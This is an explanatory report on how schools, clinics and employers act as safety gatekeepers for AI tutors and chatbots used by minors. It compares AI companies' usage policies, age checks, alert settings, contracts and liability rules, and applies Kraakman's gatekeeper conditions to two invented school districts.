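# Schools, Clinics and Employers as Safety Gatekeepers for AI Used by Minors

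## The people and companies between an AI model and a child

Schools, clinics and employers give AI tools to minors, meaning people under 18. A school may offer a chatbot that tutors in algebra, a clinic may offer an app that asks about mood between appointments, and an employer may put a writing assistant on an apprentice's laptop. Several parties stand between the underlying AI model and the child. One company trains the model, and often a different company turns it into a product and sells it. The school, clinic or employer adopts the product, and a member of its staff gives it to the child. Each party can prevent some harms but not others, so it is not obvious what each one owes the child.

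### From the model to the child

The chain starts with the model developer, the company that trains the model, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A pupil's messages usually pass through the developer's systems, but they arrive without a class list or case file, and the developer may not know that the writer is twelve. The developer can retrain or retire the model, give it built-in instructions, and set a usage policy for everyone who uses or builds on its models. In its advice on products for minors, Anthropic leaves much of the detailed safety work to the organizations that offer those products, which it calls "best situated" to understand how their users behave.

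The supplier sells or provides the finished product to the institution. When a school uses Google's Gemini chatbot, Google is both developer and supplier. Other suppliers pay to use models from other companies. Khan Academy, a US nonprofit that offers a tutor called Khanmigo, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, OpenAI and OpenRouter as companies behind its AI features, and reserves the right to change the list by updating a web page. MagicSchool, which also supplies schools, uses whichever company's model it thinks suits each tool's task. A school that signs one contract may therefore depend on several model developers without knowing which one's model answered a given pupil. The supplier sees accounts and conversations, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything.

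The institution, which EU law calls the deployer, knows things that nobody further up the chain knows, such as which pupil has just lost a parent. It sees the tool mostly through a dashboard, where it can use configuration controls. These are settings that change what a tool does or who may use it without retraining the model, and the institution has only the ones the supplier chose to build. The child uses the tool through a chat window, and the staff member, who can see the child's face, has even fewer controls than the institution.

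Parents and regulators are also involved, from outside this chain. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards of January 2026 are guidance for suppliers. Under these standards, a supplier must assure the school that every standard is met, including those that a company further up the chain has to meet. The department also refers suppliers to laws on online safety, data protection, equality and product safety, which other bodies enforce. American districts get less help. Stateline, a news service covering state government, reported that the US Department of Education has provided little guidance on AI purchases.

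Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each actor in the chain can generally see and control only what it manages itself. With system prompts, for example, the developer can write a base layer and the supplier can add its own. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that those who add a layer cannot read the others, and that the end user sees none of them.

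The same researchers tested whether the hidden layers matter. They gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, and asked for descriptions of people. All six models produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. Many of the groups came from categories that EU data protection law specially protects, such as religion and health, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about children. But suppliers tailor prompts to audiences, and a line such as "You are talking to a child" could have side effects that no teacher can inspect and the supplier may never have measured.

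### The gatekeeper's four decisions

A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent harm by refusing or limiting access to something it did not make. The term has a history in law. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might be able to stop, even if they are not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. Accountants are the standard example, since a company with false books still needs an accountant's signature, which the accountant can withhold.

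The term "gatekeeper" fits a school only roughly. The school chose the AI tutor and hopes to benefit from it, and the harm it might prevent could come from a design fault rather than misconduct. The term also obscures four separate decisions an institution makes: whether to admit a tool, for whom, with which settings, and when to withdraw it. An institution can make one of these decisions competently and have almost no power over another.

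Most people think of gatekeeping as deciding which AI tools to let in. Chicago Public Schools, for example, blocks unapproved third-party AI products on its network. Leslie Eaves of the Southern Regional Education Board, a consortium of 16 US states, told Stateline that districts should let adults test a tool before any pupil gets it. Such testing may be the best districts can do, because there is little strong research to rely on. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford overview, cites a recent review that found more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality causal studies, none of which tested a pupil-facing AI tool in US schools.

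AI tools sometimes become available to pupils before schools have decided whether to allow them. In August 2026 Google made Gemini available to school pupils of all ages, and *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) described schools still struggling to decide whether to permit it. Weeks later the two largest US districts each declared a one-year ban on generative AI for pupils. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles's covers every grade, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). Districts that do allow AI also have to decide who can use it. Charleston County in South Carolina, with nearly 50,000 pupils, has a written policy that guides which tools it allows and who should have them, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12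 School Year*.

Schools can change a setting only if the supplier has built it. In early November Google reversed its default, so that in the coming months Gemini and search will be off in schools until an administrator turns each one on. It offered no way to have search without AI. "Search and AI are deeply integrated," said Chris Phillips, its vice president for education. Districts that wanted to adjust one feature now had to accept the whole product or give it up, and giving it up is hard when so much classwork already runs on Google's software. Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

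Parents spoke at a Los Angeles school board committee on Friday, November 13, and by Monday Google's AI summaries were gone from school devices. The district probably used another company's tool to block them. Google had declined to offer a setting that would turn them off.

### Why minors in institutions are a special case

A pupil often cannot stop using a chatbot they dislike, as an adult usually can, because the law requires attendance and the teacher sets work inside the tool. The child did not choose the product and never saw the contract. The adult supervising its use is a teacher or nurse, who may never have discussed it with the child's parent or guardian.

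At home, a parent can turn Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, on or off for a child with a checkbox. If the child's account belongs to a school district, the district has that control instead. According to Khan Academy's *How do I enable or disable Khanmigo on my child's account?*, a parent cannot turn the tutor on in that case, and one who objects to access that the district gave must ask the district's administrator to remove it. An institution with that much power over what a child uses is a natural first candidate for the duty to make it safe.

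Schools, clinics and employers hold this power in different forms. A school has thousands of children for years and can make a tool part of compulsory work. A clinic sees one young patient at a time, often with a parent's agreement. Its staff hold professional licences, and what the child says there is health information. Employers meet minors only as older teenagers and tend to give them software meant for adults. A 17-year-old can quit a job, but managers have less training than teachers in noticing a child at risk, and the tool's output may end up in a personnel file. Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. A worker writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds records of late-night work, and an outside AI service classifies the result as a crisis. The employer then receives a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress, though no single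 party in the chain intended that.

### An invented district of 20,000 pupils

Suppose a US school district has 20,000 pupils aged 5 to 17. If its year groups are equal in size, about 12,000 pupils are under 13, the cutoff age in US children's privacy law. The district buys a tutoring product from a supplier that trains no models. The supplier pays a developer for access to a model and adds its own instructions, filters and teacher dashboard. The district has a contract with the supplier but not with the developer.

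The table shows who can change ten features of this tutor. The entries for memory and hours of use are based on what England's Department for Education expects of school products. Most of the others are based on controls that real suppliers and developers describe.

| Feature | Model developer | Supplier | District and its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Releases and retires versions | Picks from the versions on offer | No control |
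| System prompt | Writes any base layer | Writes the tutor's instructions | Teacher picks reading level and language from a menu |
| Content filter | Trains the model to refuse some requests; may offer a moderation tool | Builds the filter and sets its strictness | Administrator adds blocked words |
| Age band | No direct control | Builds the bands | Administrator turns features on or off for under-13s and for older pupils |
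| Memory | No direct control | Decides what the tutor carries over between chats | A switch, if the supplier built one |
| Logs | May keep its own copy for a time | Records chats and decides which roles may open them | Authorized staff read them |
| Alerts | May supply the software that flags a chat | Sets the threshold | Administrator chooses some of the recipients |
| Hours of use | No control | Sets the default limit | Teacher or administrator resets or overrides it |
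| Data retention | Sets how long it keeps prompts and answers | Sets its own period | Can ask for terms in the contract |
| Off switch | Can suspend the supplier's account | Can close the service | Teacher pauses it; administrator removes access |

The district has a fair amount of control over who uses the tutor and when, but very little over what the tutor tells a child. The supplier also decides how the district's controls work. Knowt, a study-tool company, lets administrators set AI features separately for pupils under 13 and for older ones, but the under-13 settings apply to every school in the organization, so a cautious elementary school cannot choose stricter settings of its own. Skill Struck's *Admin tools in Chat for Schools* describes built-in filters to which administrators can add words. Adding words helps catch slang the supplier missed, but does very little to catch a worrying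 conversation in ordinary language.

A change made by an AI developer can affect pupils even when the district changes nothing. Under its *Model deprecations* policy, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Once a model is retired, requests to it fail. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and retired it on November 30. A supplier using that model had two months, both in term time, to choose a replacement and test it for use by children. Anthropic emails its own customers, so the supplier would hear directly, but the district would rely on the supplier to pass the news on.

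Data retention can change in the same way. According to MagicSchool's *AI data privacy* page, Anthropic and OpenAI certify that MagicSchool operates with zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store prompts and answers. But under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models for 30 days, with exceptions for some organizations. The old terms still apply to its other models. If the invented district's supplier had a zero-retention arrangement and moved the tutor to a stronger model, the developer could start storing pupils' words for 30 days.

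Who receives an alert depends heavily on a product's default settings. Khanmigo emails a pupil's teacher when it flags a chat. Administrators also get the most serious alerts, which rest on a high-confidence score from OpenAI's moderation tool, but only if someone has added them to a list by hand. Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?* warns that this list starts empty. Knowt's chat tool notifies the administrator but not the teacher. If the invented district switched from one product to the other, the duty to read a message about self-harm would pass to a different person, perhaps without either of them realizing. England's Department for Education wants to close this gap by preventing the product from starting until the school enters and confirms contact details for its safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for acting on signs that a child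 is at risk.

Teachers, administrators and AI companies can all cut off pupils' access to an AI tutor. A teacher can pause Khanmigo for some or all pupils for up to four hours, after which it turns back on automatically, according to Khan Academy's *How do I disable or turn off Khanmigo for my students?* Only an administrator can remove it permanently. Anthropic says it may suspend organizations that repeatedly break its rules on minors. Suspending a supplier could turn off its tutor in every district it serves, including those that had done nothing wrong.

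### Who should carry the main duty

If one of the 20,000 pupils is harmed, each party can point to a row of the table that somebody else controls. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how actors tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each actor contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without excusing the organization that uses the system. That is a sensible way to share blame afterwards, but it gives less help in deciding who must act first, before anyone knows what will go wrong. There are three main views on that question.

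One view places the main duty on the institution, because it knows the children and can refuse the tool. Another places it on the model developer and the supplier, because they made the tool and control most of what it does. The third places it on an outside authority, which would approve products before children use them or impose a moratorium until it can. Supporters of this view argue that districts lack the means to judge AI products and that companies have a commercial reason to approve their own.

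## What AI companies' rules ask of institutions that serve minors

AI companies set their rules for minors' use in the usage policies and contracts that customers must accept before using a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep control of the model but leave most of the work of protecting minors to the account holder, usually the supplier. A few of the duties are ones only a school could carry out, and the school may never have seen the documents that contain them.

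### Anthropic's guidelines for products that minors use

Anthropic limits its consumer services, including its chatbot, to people aged 18 and over, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*. A 17-year-old can still use the model behind the chatbot at school, through an AI tutor built by another company, if that company follows Anthropic's guidelines for organizations serving minors.

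Anthropic writes that organizations serving minors "should" add safety features such as age verification, filtering of harmful content, ways to monitor and report problems, and guidance that teaches minors to use the product responsibly. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which organizations should use together with their own measures. The prompt can change how the model talks to a child, but it cannot check the child's age or alert a teacher, and Anthropic warns that such measures are "not infallible". Organizations must comply with child safety and privacy law, and should say so on their website or somewhere similarly public. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI system rather than a person.

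How much of this is compulsory is unclear. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (the version in force in late November 2026), products serving minors "must comply" with the guidelines, and Anthropic tells developers that it "requires" the safeguards in them. Yet most of the guidelines are things a supplier "should" do, and Anthropic introduces its four examples with "may include, but are not limited to". The most likely reading is that a supplier must have some safety measures suited to children but may choose which ones. A supplier that took pupils' ages from the school's class lists and did no checking of its own could reasonably claim to comply.

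Anthropic says it will audit organizations periodically. If an organization has a high rate of violations and lacks the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to add them. If it refuses, or if the violations continue, Anthropic may suspend or close its account. An organization without these safeguards may therefore face no consequences until its users break the rules often. Anthropic does not explain how it counts violations, but its usage policy mostly bans particular kinds of content and conduct, such as asking for methods of self-harm. A count of violations would probably miss a lonely 12-year-old who talks to an AI algebra tutor for three hours every night, because that breaks none of those rules.

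Anthropic justifies leaving so much to developers by citing their control as well as their knowledge of their users. It says they are "best positioned" to deal with the risks because they control the product's design, its users and the content that flows through it. The supplier of a school's AI tutor fits that description, but the school controls only who the users are. Anthropic still addresses its guidelines to any organization that lets minors interact directly with a product built on its models, which includes a school that gives its students an AI tutor. Taken literally, the guidelines would require the school to add filters and age checks to software it cannot change. Anthropic probably did not intend this, since it can suspend only its own customers' accounts, but the wording leaves the school's position unclear.

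Anthropic does some of the safety work itself. It trains its models to refuse requests that sexualize or endanger minors, monitors traffic for policy violations, and reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. It also promises to report cases where a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation, but its policy contains no similar promise about a pupil who writes about suicide. School staff would probably learn of such a message only through an alert or log that the supplier had built.

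### Who checks a pupil's age

The companies disagree about whether minors should use their models at all and about who should check a user's age. When a teacher builds a quiz bot for a class of 14-year-olds using an API, which lets outside software call a company's model, the teacher holds the account, so the AI company's rules apply directly to the teacher.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March 23, would prohibit the bot. Account holders must be at least 18 and may not build the API into any service that is aimed at under-18s or that under-18s are likely to use. If the teacher were in the United States and used the free version, Google could also use the pupils' messages to improve its products, and human reviewers might read them. OpenAI would allow the bot if every pupil's parent or guardian consented, as the May 2025 version of its services agreement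 requires for minors. Anthropic would also allow the bot, but would count the teacher as an organization serving minors. The teacher would have to tell the class that the bot was an AI and work out what other safeguards it needed.

Google's ban does not cover direct use of Google Cloud, the company's computing platform for businesses, which has its own terms. Khan Academy evidently uses Google's models under some other agreement. The ban also does not cover Google's own chatbot. A 10-year-old can use Gemini in a school that has turned it on, but a teacher at the same school is not allowed to connect a quiz bot for students to Gemini through the ordinary API.

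Microsoft leaves the age check to the school. Its Copilot Chat, an AI assistant that schools get with their Microsoft 365 accounts, is for pupils aged 13 and over. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for Students 13+*, a post by a Microsoft employee (jseghersMSFT, 2025), the administrator first marks the organization as a school, then labels each account "Minor", "NotAdult" or "Adult". Pupils aged 13 and over get the "NotAdult" label, which gives them access. Microsoft's *Empowering teen students to achieve more with Copilot Chat* (2025, updated June 2026) gives the same minimum age.

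Copilot Chat should be blocked by default for pupils with no age-group label, because Microsoft's *Step 9* instructions require a school to set a pupil's age group before that pupil can use it. The risk is that a school enters the wrong age group. Microsoft recommends setting the labels in bulk, and a middle school with pupils aged 11 to 14 has to split its list by date of birth and update it as children turn 13. If an 11-year-old gets the wrong label, the instructions describe no second check that would catch it.

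Outside school, Microsoft itself sets the minimum age for its consumer Copilot. The minimum is 13 unless a country has a different one, and it applies whether or not a parent consents.

### What OpenAI does in ChatGPT and leaves to suppliers elsewhere

When a teenager uses ChatGPT at home, OpenAI provides most of the safeguards. Since August 2026 it has automatically moved users to a teen version of the chatbot if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). That version is more careful about self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings. ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks.

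These rules come from the Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI added in December 2025 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) presents the principles as a guide to how ChatGPT should treat people aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, such as signs of possible self-harm. In July OpenAI added an alert that tells parents when it has closed a linked account over violent threats, according to *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists no advertising for teenagers on any plan, though adults on the cheaper plans may see it.

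OpenAI designed the teen version for use outside the classroom. Its product for American schools is ChatGPT for Teachers, which is free for verified staff until June 2028. OpenAI says the plan "is not for students", though student accounts may come later. Pupils do use OpenAI's models in class, but through other companies' products, such as Khan Academy's tutor and Copilot Chat, which Microsoft has advertised to schools as "powered by GPT-5".

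A supplier that builds a tutor on OpenAI's API does not get ChatGPT's age estimates or parental alerts. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised people using ChatGPT and its other consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encouraged businesses that build on its API to follow the same principle but did not require them to.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) announced a set of written safety policies that any developer can use for free. Each policy is a prompt that defines one kind of harmful content. A supplier gives the policy and a pupil's message to a separate model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges whether the message breaks the policy. The supplier then decides how to respond, for example by blocking the message or warning a teacher.

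The first six policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. None is specifically about suicide or self-harm, which ChatGPT's own teen protections do cover. OpenAI calls the set "a starting point" and acknowledges it does not reflect all the company's internal policies and safeguards. OpenAI explains, much as Anthropic does, that developers are "best positioned" to understand the risks of their own products.

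A supplier that sells to schools can get each pupil's age from the school's records, whereas OpenAI often has to guess, and a maths tutor can refuse whole subjects that a general chatbot has to handle. But these advantages don't give the supplier the skill to write a good classifier. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's media group that advised OpenAI on the policies, said that developers are often "starting from scratch". A small tutoring company is unlikely to match what OpenAI has built for ChatGPT, so a 14-year-old may have weaker protection using the company's tutor in a supervised classroom than using ChatGPT alone at home.

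### Decisions about a child that a person must review

The rules above cover a model's responses to children. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how adults may use a model's output about a child, and school staff often have to apply these limits.

Anthropic lists high-risk uses in which a model's recommendation could seriously affect a person's life. In education, these are admissions, exams that decide admission or graduation, findings of academic misconduct, and suspension or expulsion. The list also covers diagnosing health conditions, including mental health conditions, and judging a worker's performance, so it applies to clinics and employers of teenagers too. For each use, Anthropic requires that a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it, and that the person affected be clearly told that AI was involved.

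Under Anthropic's rules, a deputy head who pastes an essay into a Claude-based tool and asks whether the pupil cheated must judge the matter herself before making any finding, and must tell the pupil that she used AI. These duties don't apply to marking a weekly essay or a multiple-choice test, even a test that decides who graduates. They also don't apply to "internal drafting", which seems to include summarizing a pupil's behavior record for an expulsion hearing. That exemption is questionable, because a slanted summary can influence a hearing about as much as a recommendation can. The duty to disclose is also weak for young children. Anthropic requires the school to inform the individual and does not mention parents, so telling a seven-year-old would be enough.

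OpenAI's equivalent rule is shorter. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using its services to automate high-stakes actions in education, medicine or employment without human review. OpenAI does not require the reviewer to be qualified or the school to tell the pupil. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the latest change as clarifying the company's protections for minors and its requirements for high-stakes uses.

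OpenAI has a much stricter rule for teachers. Its *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) prohibit them from using any output about a person for a purpose that could have a legal or material impact on that person, such as an educational decision. The ban applies even if a human reviews the output. Yet the terms also give "learning assessment" as an example of proper use, so a teacher who had ChatGPT mark an end-of-term test could not be sure which clause applied.

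Rules against inferring people's emotions also affect schools in ways their staff might not expect. OpenAI bans the practice in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and Anthropic has a similar ban that applies everywhere. The exception would cover an alert about self-harm, but it might not cover an AI tutor that slowed down because a pupil seemed bored or frustrated.

The other rule restricts testing. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" without defining the term, and Anthropic prohibits getting around its safeguards without its permission. If a district has adults try an AI tutor before pupils use it, a thorough trial would include staff posing as a distressed child or trying to make the tutor respond inappropriately. A district could not tell from OpenAI's policy alone whether that was allowed.

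### The companies' rules side by side

The table compares the rules for five ways a minor might use these companies' models. In the API columns, the account holder is usually the supplier.

| | Product built on Anthropic's API | Product built on OpenAI's API | ChatGPT | Product built on the Gemini API | Microsoft Copilot Chat in a school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | None in the guidelines | None stated, but minors need a parent's or guardian's consent | 13 | 18 | 13 |
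| Who checks age | Account holder | Account holder, who must make sure of consent | OpenAI, from a stated or estimated age | Account holder, who must keep minors out | School |
| Who filters | Account holder, in addition to Anthropic's own safeguards | Account holder, with OpenAI's tools if it wants them | OpenAI | Account holder chooses the safety settings | Microsoft |
| Who monitors | Account holder; Anthropic looks for policy violations | Account holder; OpenAI looks for policy violations | OpenAI, with some alerts to linked parents | Google logs paid use for a limited time to find violations | School administrators, with Microsoft's tools |
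| What the company keeps for itself | Model training, audits, reports of child sexual abuse | Model training, reports of child sexual abuse | Age estimates, teen defaults, the choice of which alerts exist | Review of apps with looser safety settings | Built-in protections |
| Sanction | Request to add safeguards, then suspension or closure | Suspension of one user or of the whole service | Loss of the account | Left to Google's general API terms | None in the 2025 setup guide |

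The table leaves out Google's own Gemini chatbot, which schools may open to pupils of any age.

Suspending a supplier's account can cut off schools that did nothing wrong. When one person breaks the rules, OpenAI can first ask its customer to suspend that user, and it acts itself only if the customer is slow. It can suspend the whole service if the customer breaks the rules, without warning if reasonably necessary.

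### The missing contract

The hypothetical district of 20,000 pupils has no contract with the developer whose model runs its AI tutor. If that developer is OpenAI, OpenAI's services agreement gives a good idea of the terms the tutor's supplier has accepted.

The supplier is responsible for everything its users do, and OpenAI's definition of users includes students. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit academic dishonesty, so a pupil who gets the tutor to write a history essay has arguably put the supplier in breach. The supplier is also "solely responsible" for judging whether the model's answers are accurate and appropriate for its purpose. If a parent sues OpenAI over something the tutor told a child, the supplier has agreed to defend OpenAI and cover the damages. The agreement limits most claims to what the supplier paid over the previous twelve months, but that limit does not apply to this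 obligation, so a small company could owe far more than it has.

OpenAI and the supplier state in their agreement that they do not intend it to give any rights to a third party, so neither the district nor a pupil can enforce it. A parent could still bring a claim that does not depend on the contract, such as negligence. But the district has no right under it to demand, for example, that OpenAI warn it before the model changes. OpenAI promises to notify its customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do, but this might not cover an update that left every function working and made the model worse at answering a distressed child.

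Some of the developer's rules also depend on school staff. Anthropic's usage policy applies to everyone who submits text to its models, including the end users of other companies' products. On paper, it binds the deputy head who asks the tool about a suspected cheat and the 12-year-old who types a question about fractions. Neither has agreed to anything with Anthropic or is likely to have heard of the policy. Anthropic's guidelines for organizations serving minors contain no instruction for suppliers to pass the high-risk rules on to schools. Unless the supplier does so, the deputy head is unlikely to know that she must review the finding herself and tell the pupil that AI was used.

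Some schools deal directly with a developer. A school that uses Gemini has an agreement with Google, and one that uses Copilot Chat has an agreement with Microsoft, though the model may come from OpenAI. OpenAI's teacher terms create a contract with the school when a single teacher accepts the terms on its behalf and confirms that the school has authorized this. The school is then responsible for any notices and permissions that the law requires for pupils' data, and for making sure that the teacher follows school policy.

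In return, the school gets a data privacy agreement but very little protection if anything else goes wrong. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. ChatGPT for Teachers is free, so the limit for a school that relies on these terms is $100.

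## The case for the institution as main gatekeeper

OpenAI's $100 liability limit leaves nearly all the risk of its free teacher plan with the school. Many school leaders argue that schools should hold the main safety duty regardless of contract terms. A school knows the child and what the tool is for. It can withhold the tool, it already has a legal duty to supervise, and it answers to parents and usually to an elected board. A clinic or employer could make parts of the same case, though parents don't elect its managers.

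### Knowing the child

Keith Krueger, head of the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), an association of US school technology leaders, writes in *From Risk to Readiness* that schools are "uniquely positioned" to work with families, provide guardrails and teach pupils to question AI. Krueger argues that banning AI "simply removes adult guidance", because pupils keep using it on their own devices. A district leader quoted in Ward (2026), *How one district is setting guardrails around AI innovation*, likewise says the choice is "guided or ungoverned AI" rather than AI or no AI.

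Whether a tool is good for a child often depends on facts that only the school has. Using software to turn a pupil's spoken sentences into neat paragraphs may be cheating in one English class and a disability accommodation in another. Anthropic's "best situated" argument is based on a similar point.

A school can know a child very well but understand little about an AI tool. In The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024), Michael Matsuda, then superintendent of a school district in Anaheim, said that districts could use tech-minded teachers and internal IT staff to help assess AI tools, as long as they had the policies "to really vet some of these things".

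### Refusing access

A school district controls the devices and accounts it gives out. The Los Angeles district, with half a million pupils, removed Google's AI summaries from its devices without Google's help. Fairfax County in Virginia built plug-ins to do the same, according to the Associated Press's *Los Angeles Schools Block Google's AI Features, Consider Dropping Tech Giant's Products* (2026).

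Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reported that turning generative AI off for a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible. Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, told a US Senate subcommittee in June that AI had reached schools through the personal habits of pupils and teachers, "bypassing institutional gatekeepers entirely". She calls it an "arrival technology" (Mote, 2026).

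Krueger's point about personal devices also weakens the claim that schools can withhold access. If pupils will use AI on their phones whatever the school does, the school isn't much of a gatekeeper for AI in general. The claim still holds in a narrower form, where the school's duty covers only the tools it gives to children.

### The duty to supervise

American schools get part of their authority over pupils from the old doctrine of *in loco parentis* ("in the place of a parent"). A parent who sends a child to school hands some parental power to the teacher, who also takes on a duty of care. In many states, a school must supervise pupils as carefully as a sensible parent would in the same circumstances. A family that sues for negligent supervision has to show that the school fell short of that standard, that the harm was foreseeable, and that proper supervision would probably have prevented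 it.

In *Mirand v. City of New York* (1994), New York's highest court ruled for two sisters injured in an attack at their high school after one of them had received a death threat. A district that ignored an alert about a pupil's self-harm could be held liable on similar grounds. It would be much harder to show that a district should have foreseen one dangerous answer from an AI tutor that had given safe answers all year.

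The duty also weakens outside school. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), a case about a pupil's social media posts, the US Supreme Court said that schools rarely stand in the place of parents when pupils speak off campus. A pupil who talks to the school's AI tutor at home at 10 p.m. is somewhere between the two settings, because the pupil is off campus but using a school service.

Even where the duty is clear, a family may not be able to enforce it. Public schools are part of government, and state law often protects them from lawsuits. In Texas, an extreme case, the tort claims law lets people sue a school district over injuries involving motor vehicles and very little else. Many other states protect discretionary policy decisions, which might include the choice of an AI tutor. Federal constitutional claims rarely help, since most federal appeals courts have held that compulsory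 attendance alone does not oblige a school to protect pupils from harm by private parties.

English state schools have no comparable immunity. Since the nineteenth century, English courts have compared a teacher's duty of care with that of a careful parent, and schools also have statutory duties to safeguard pupils. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence, because the lesson was part of the teaching the school had undertaken to provide. A lawyer could argue that when an AI tutor teaches part of the curriculum, its supplier is in the same position as that contractor. A court might equally treat the tutor as equipment, like a textbook, and ask only whether the school chose and supervised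 it carefully.

### Answering to parents and boards

School leaders often describe this part of the argument as local control. CoSN and AASA, the US school superintendents' association, wrote a toolkit to help districts defend their use of technology, and CoSN's *Communicating the Value of Education Technology* lists "maintaining local control" as one of its aims. When Google changed its school settings in November, the Leander district in Texas sought assurances about local control and student safety, according to Hill Country News' *Google AI dispute raises questions for local schools* (2026).

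CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey with 607 responses from school technology leaders, found little support for state mandates. Only 15% wanted formal state requirements on student safety when using AI tools, and 18% wanted them on data privacy. For both, 55% preferred non-binding guidance, partly because respondents feared unfunded mandates. Respondents themselves would also lose authority under a state mandate. Still, another 24% wanted the state to draw up a set of approved options on student safety, so 39% wanted something firmer than guidance on that issue.

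In Los Angeles, local accountability got results, but the district was not very open. It removed the AI summaries within days of hearing from parents but did not announce the change, and a parents' group found out what had happened by asking families to send in videos of their children's laptop screens. Education Week (2026) reported that senior administrators had imposed the earlier ban on pupils' use of AI on their own authority, without a board vote on AI, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. Board member Kelly Gonez thought that an earlier policy was still in force.

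On December 1, parents from eight states sued Google, seeking an order to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, according to the Associated Press's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). A school board can be held accountable for its own decisions, but no single board could remove Gemini from all of Google's education products.

### Textbooks and web filters

Schools have already acted as gatekeepers for textbooks. In most US states, districts choose their own. A committee of teachers typically reviews the candidates, parents can inspect them, and the board votes. In roughly twenty states, including Texas and Florida, the state first reviews books and publishes a list. Under both systems, reviewers can read the whole book before any child does, and its text stays the same for every pupil until the next adoption. But an AI tutor gives each pupil different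 answers, and the supplier can change the model in the middle of a school year. The textbook process is a good precedent for deciding whether to admit a tool, but it offers little guidance on supervising the tool afterwards.

Web filtering is a closer precedent for making schools the gatekeepers of pupils' AI use. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, US schools that take certain federal discounts on internet service must block obscene images and other images harmful to minors. They must also monitor pupils' online activity and hold a public hearing or meeting on their internet safety policy. Each school board decides what else is inappropriate for minors, and the law bars federal agencies from setting the criteria. Under statutory safeguarding guidance, schools in England should have suitable filtering and monitoring systems.

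The American law avoids the problem of immunity because the federal government can withhold the discount without anyone having to sue. A similar condition could, for example, require a district to name someone to receive an AI tool's alerts. But the filtering rule covers images, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's written advice about dieting. Many filters also work by blocking websites, whereas Google's AI summaries appear on a search page that the school wants to keep open.

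### Kraakman's conditions in two districts

Kraakman set out four conditions for a gatekeeper duty to work. First, there must be serious misconduct that penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. Second, the gatekeeper must not have enough reason of its own to step in. Third, it must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's preferences or alternatives. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

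Suppose a state is considering such a duty for two districts, one with 100,000 pupils and the other with 1,200 pupils in three schools. Deterrence works the same way for both. A company like Google has plenty of money and is easy to sue, so direct penalties may work well without a gatekeeper. Penalties work less well against a start-up that could go bankrupt before a court rules, or against harm that nobody at the supplier foresaw.

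The districts differ more in their own reasons to act. A large district often has organized parents and local reporters watching it, and Los Angeles blocked the AI summaries without a court order. A legal duty might add little there. Staff in the three-school district may care just as much and know every child by name, but it may be nobody's job to notice that an update has added a chatbot to the reading software.

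Large and small districts can both refuse an AI tutor, and the refusal will hold on school devices. A supplier that one district turns away can't reach the same pupils through the district next door, whereas a company turned away by its accountant can look for another. The supplier can still reach those pupils at home if it sells a consumer version. When the AI is built into a product that schools already depend on, a large district is in a much better position because it can buy or build a blocking tool.

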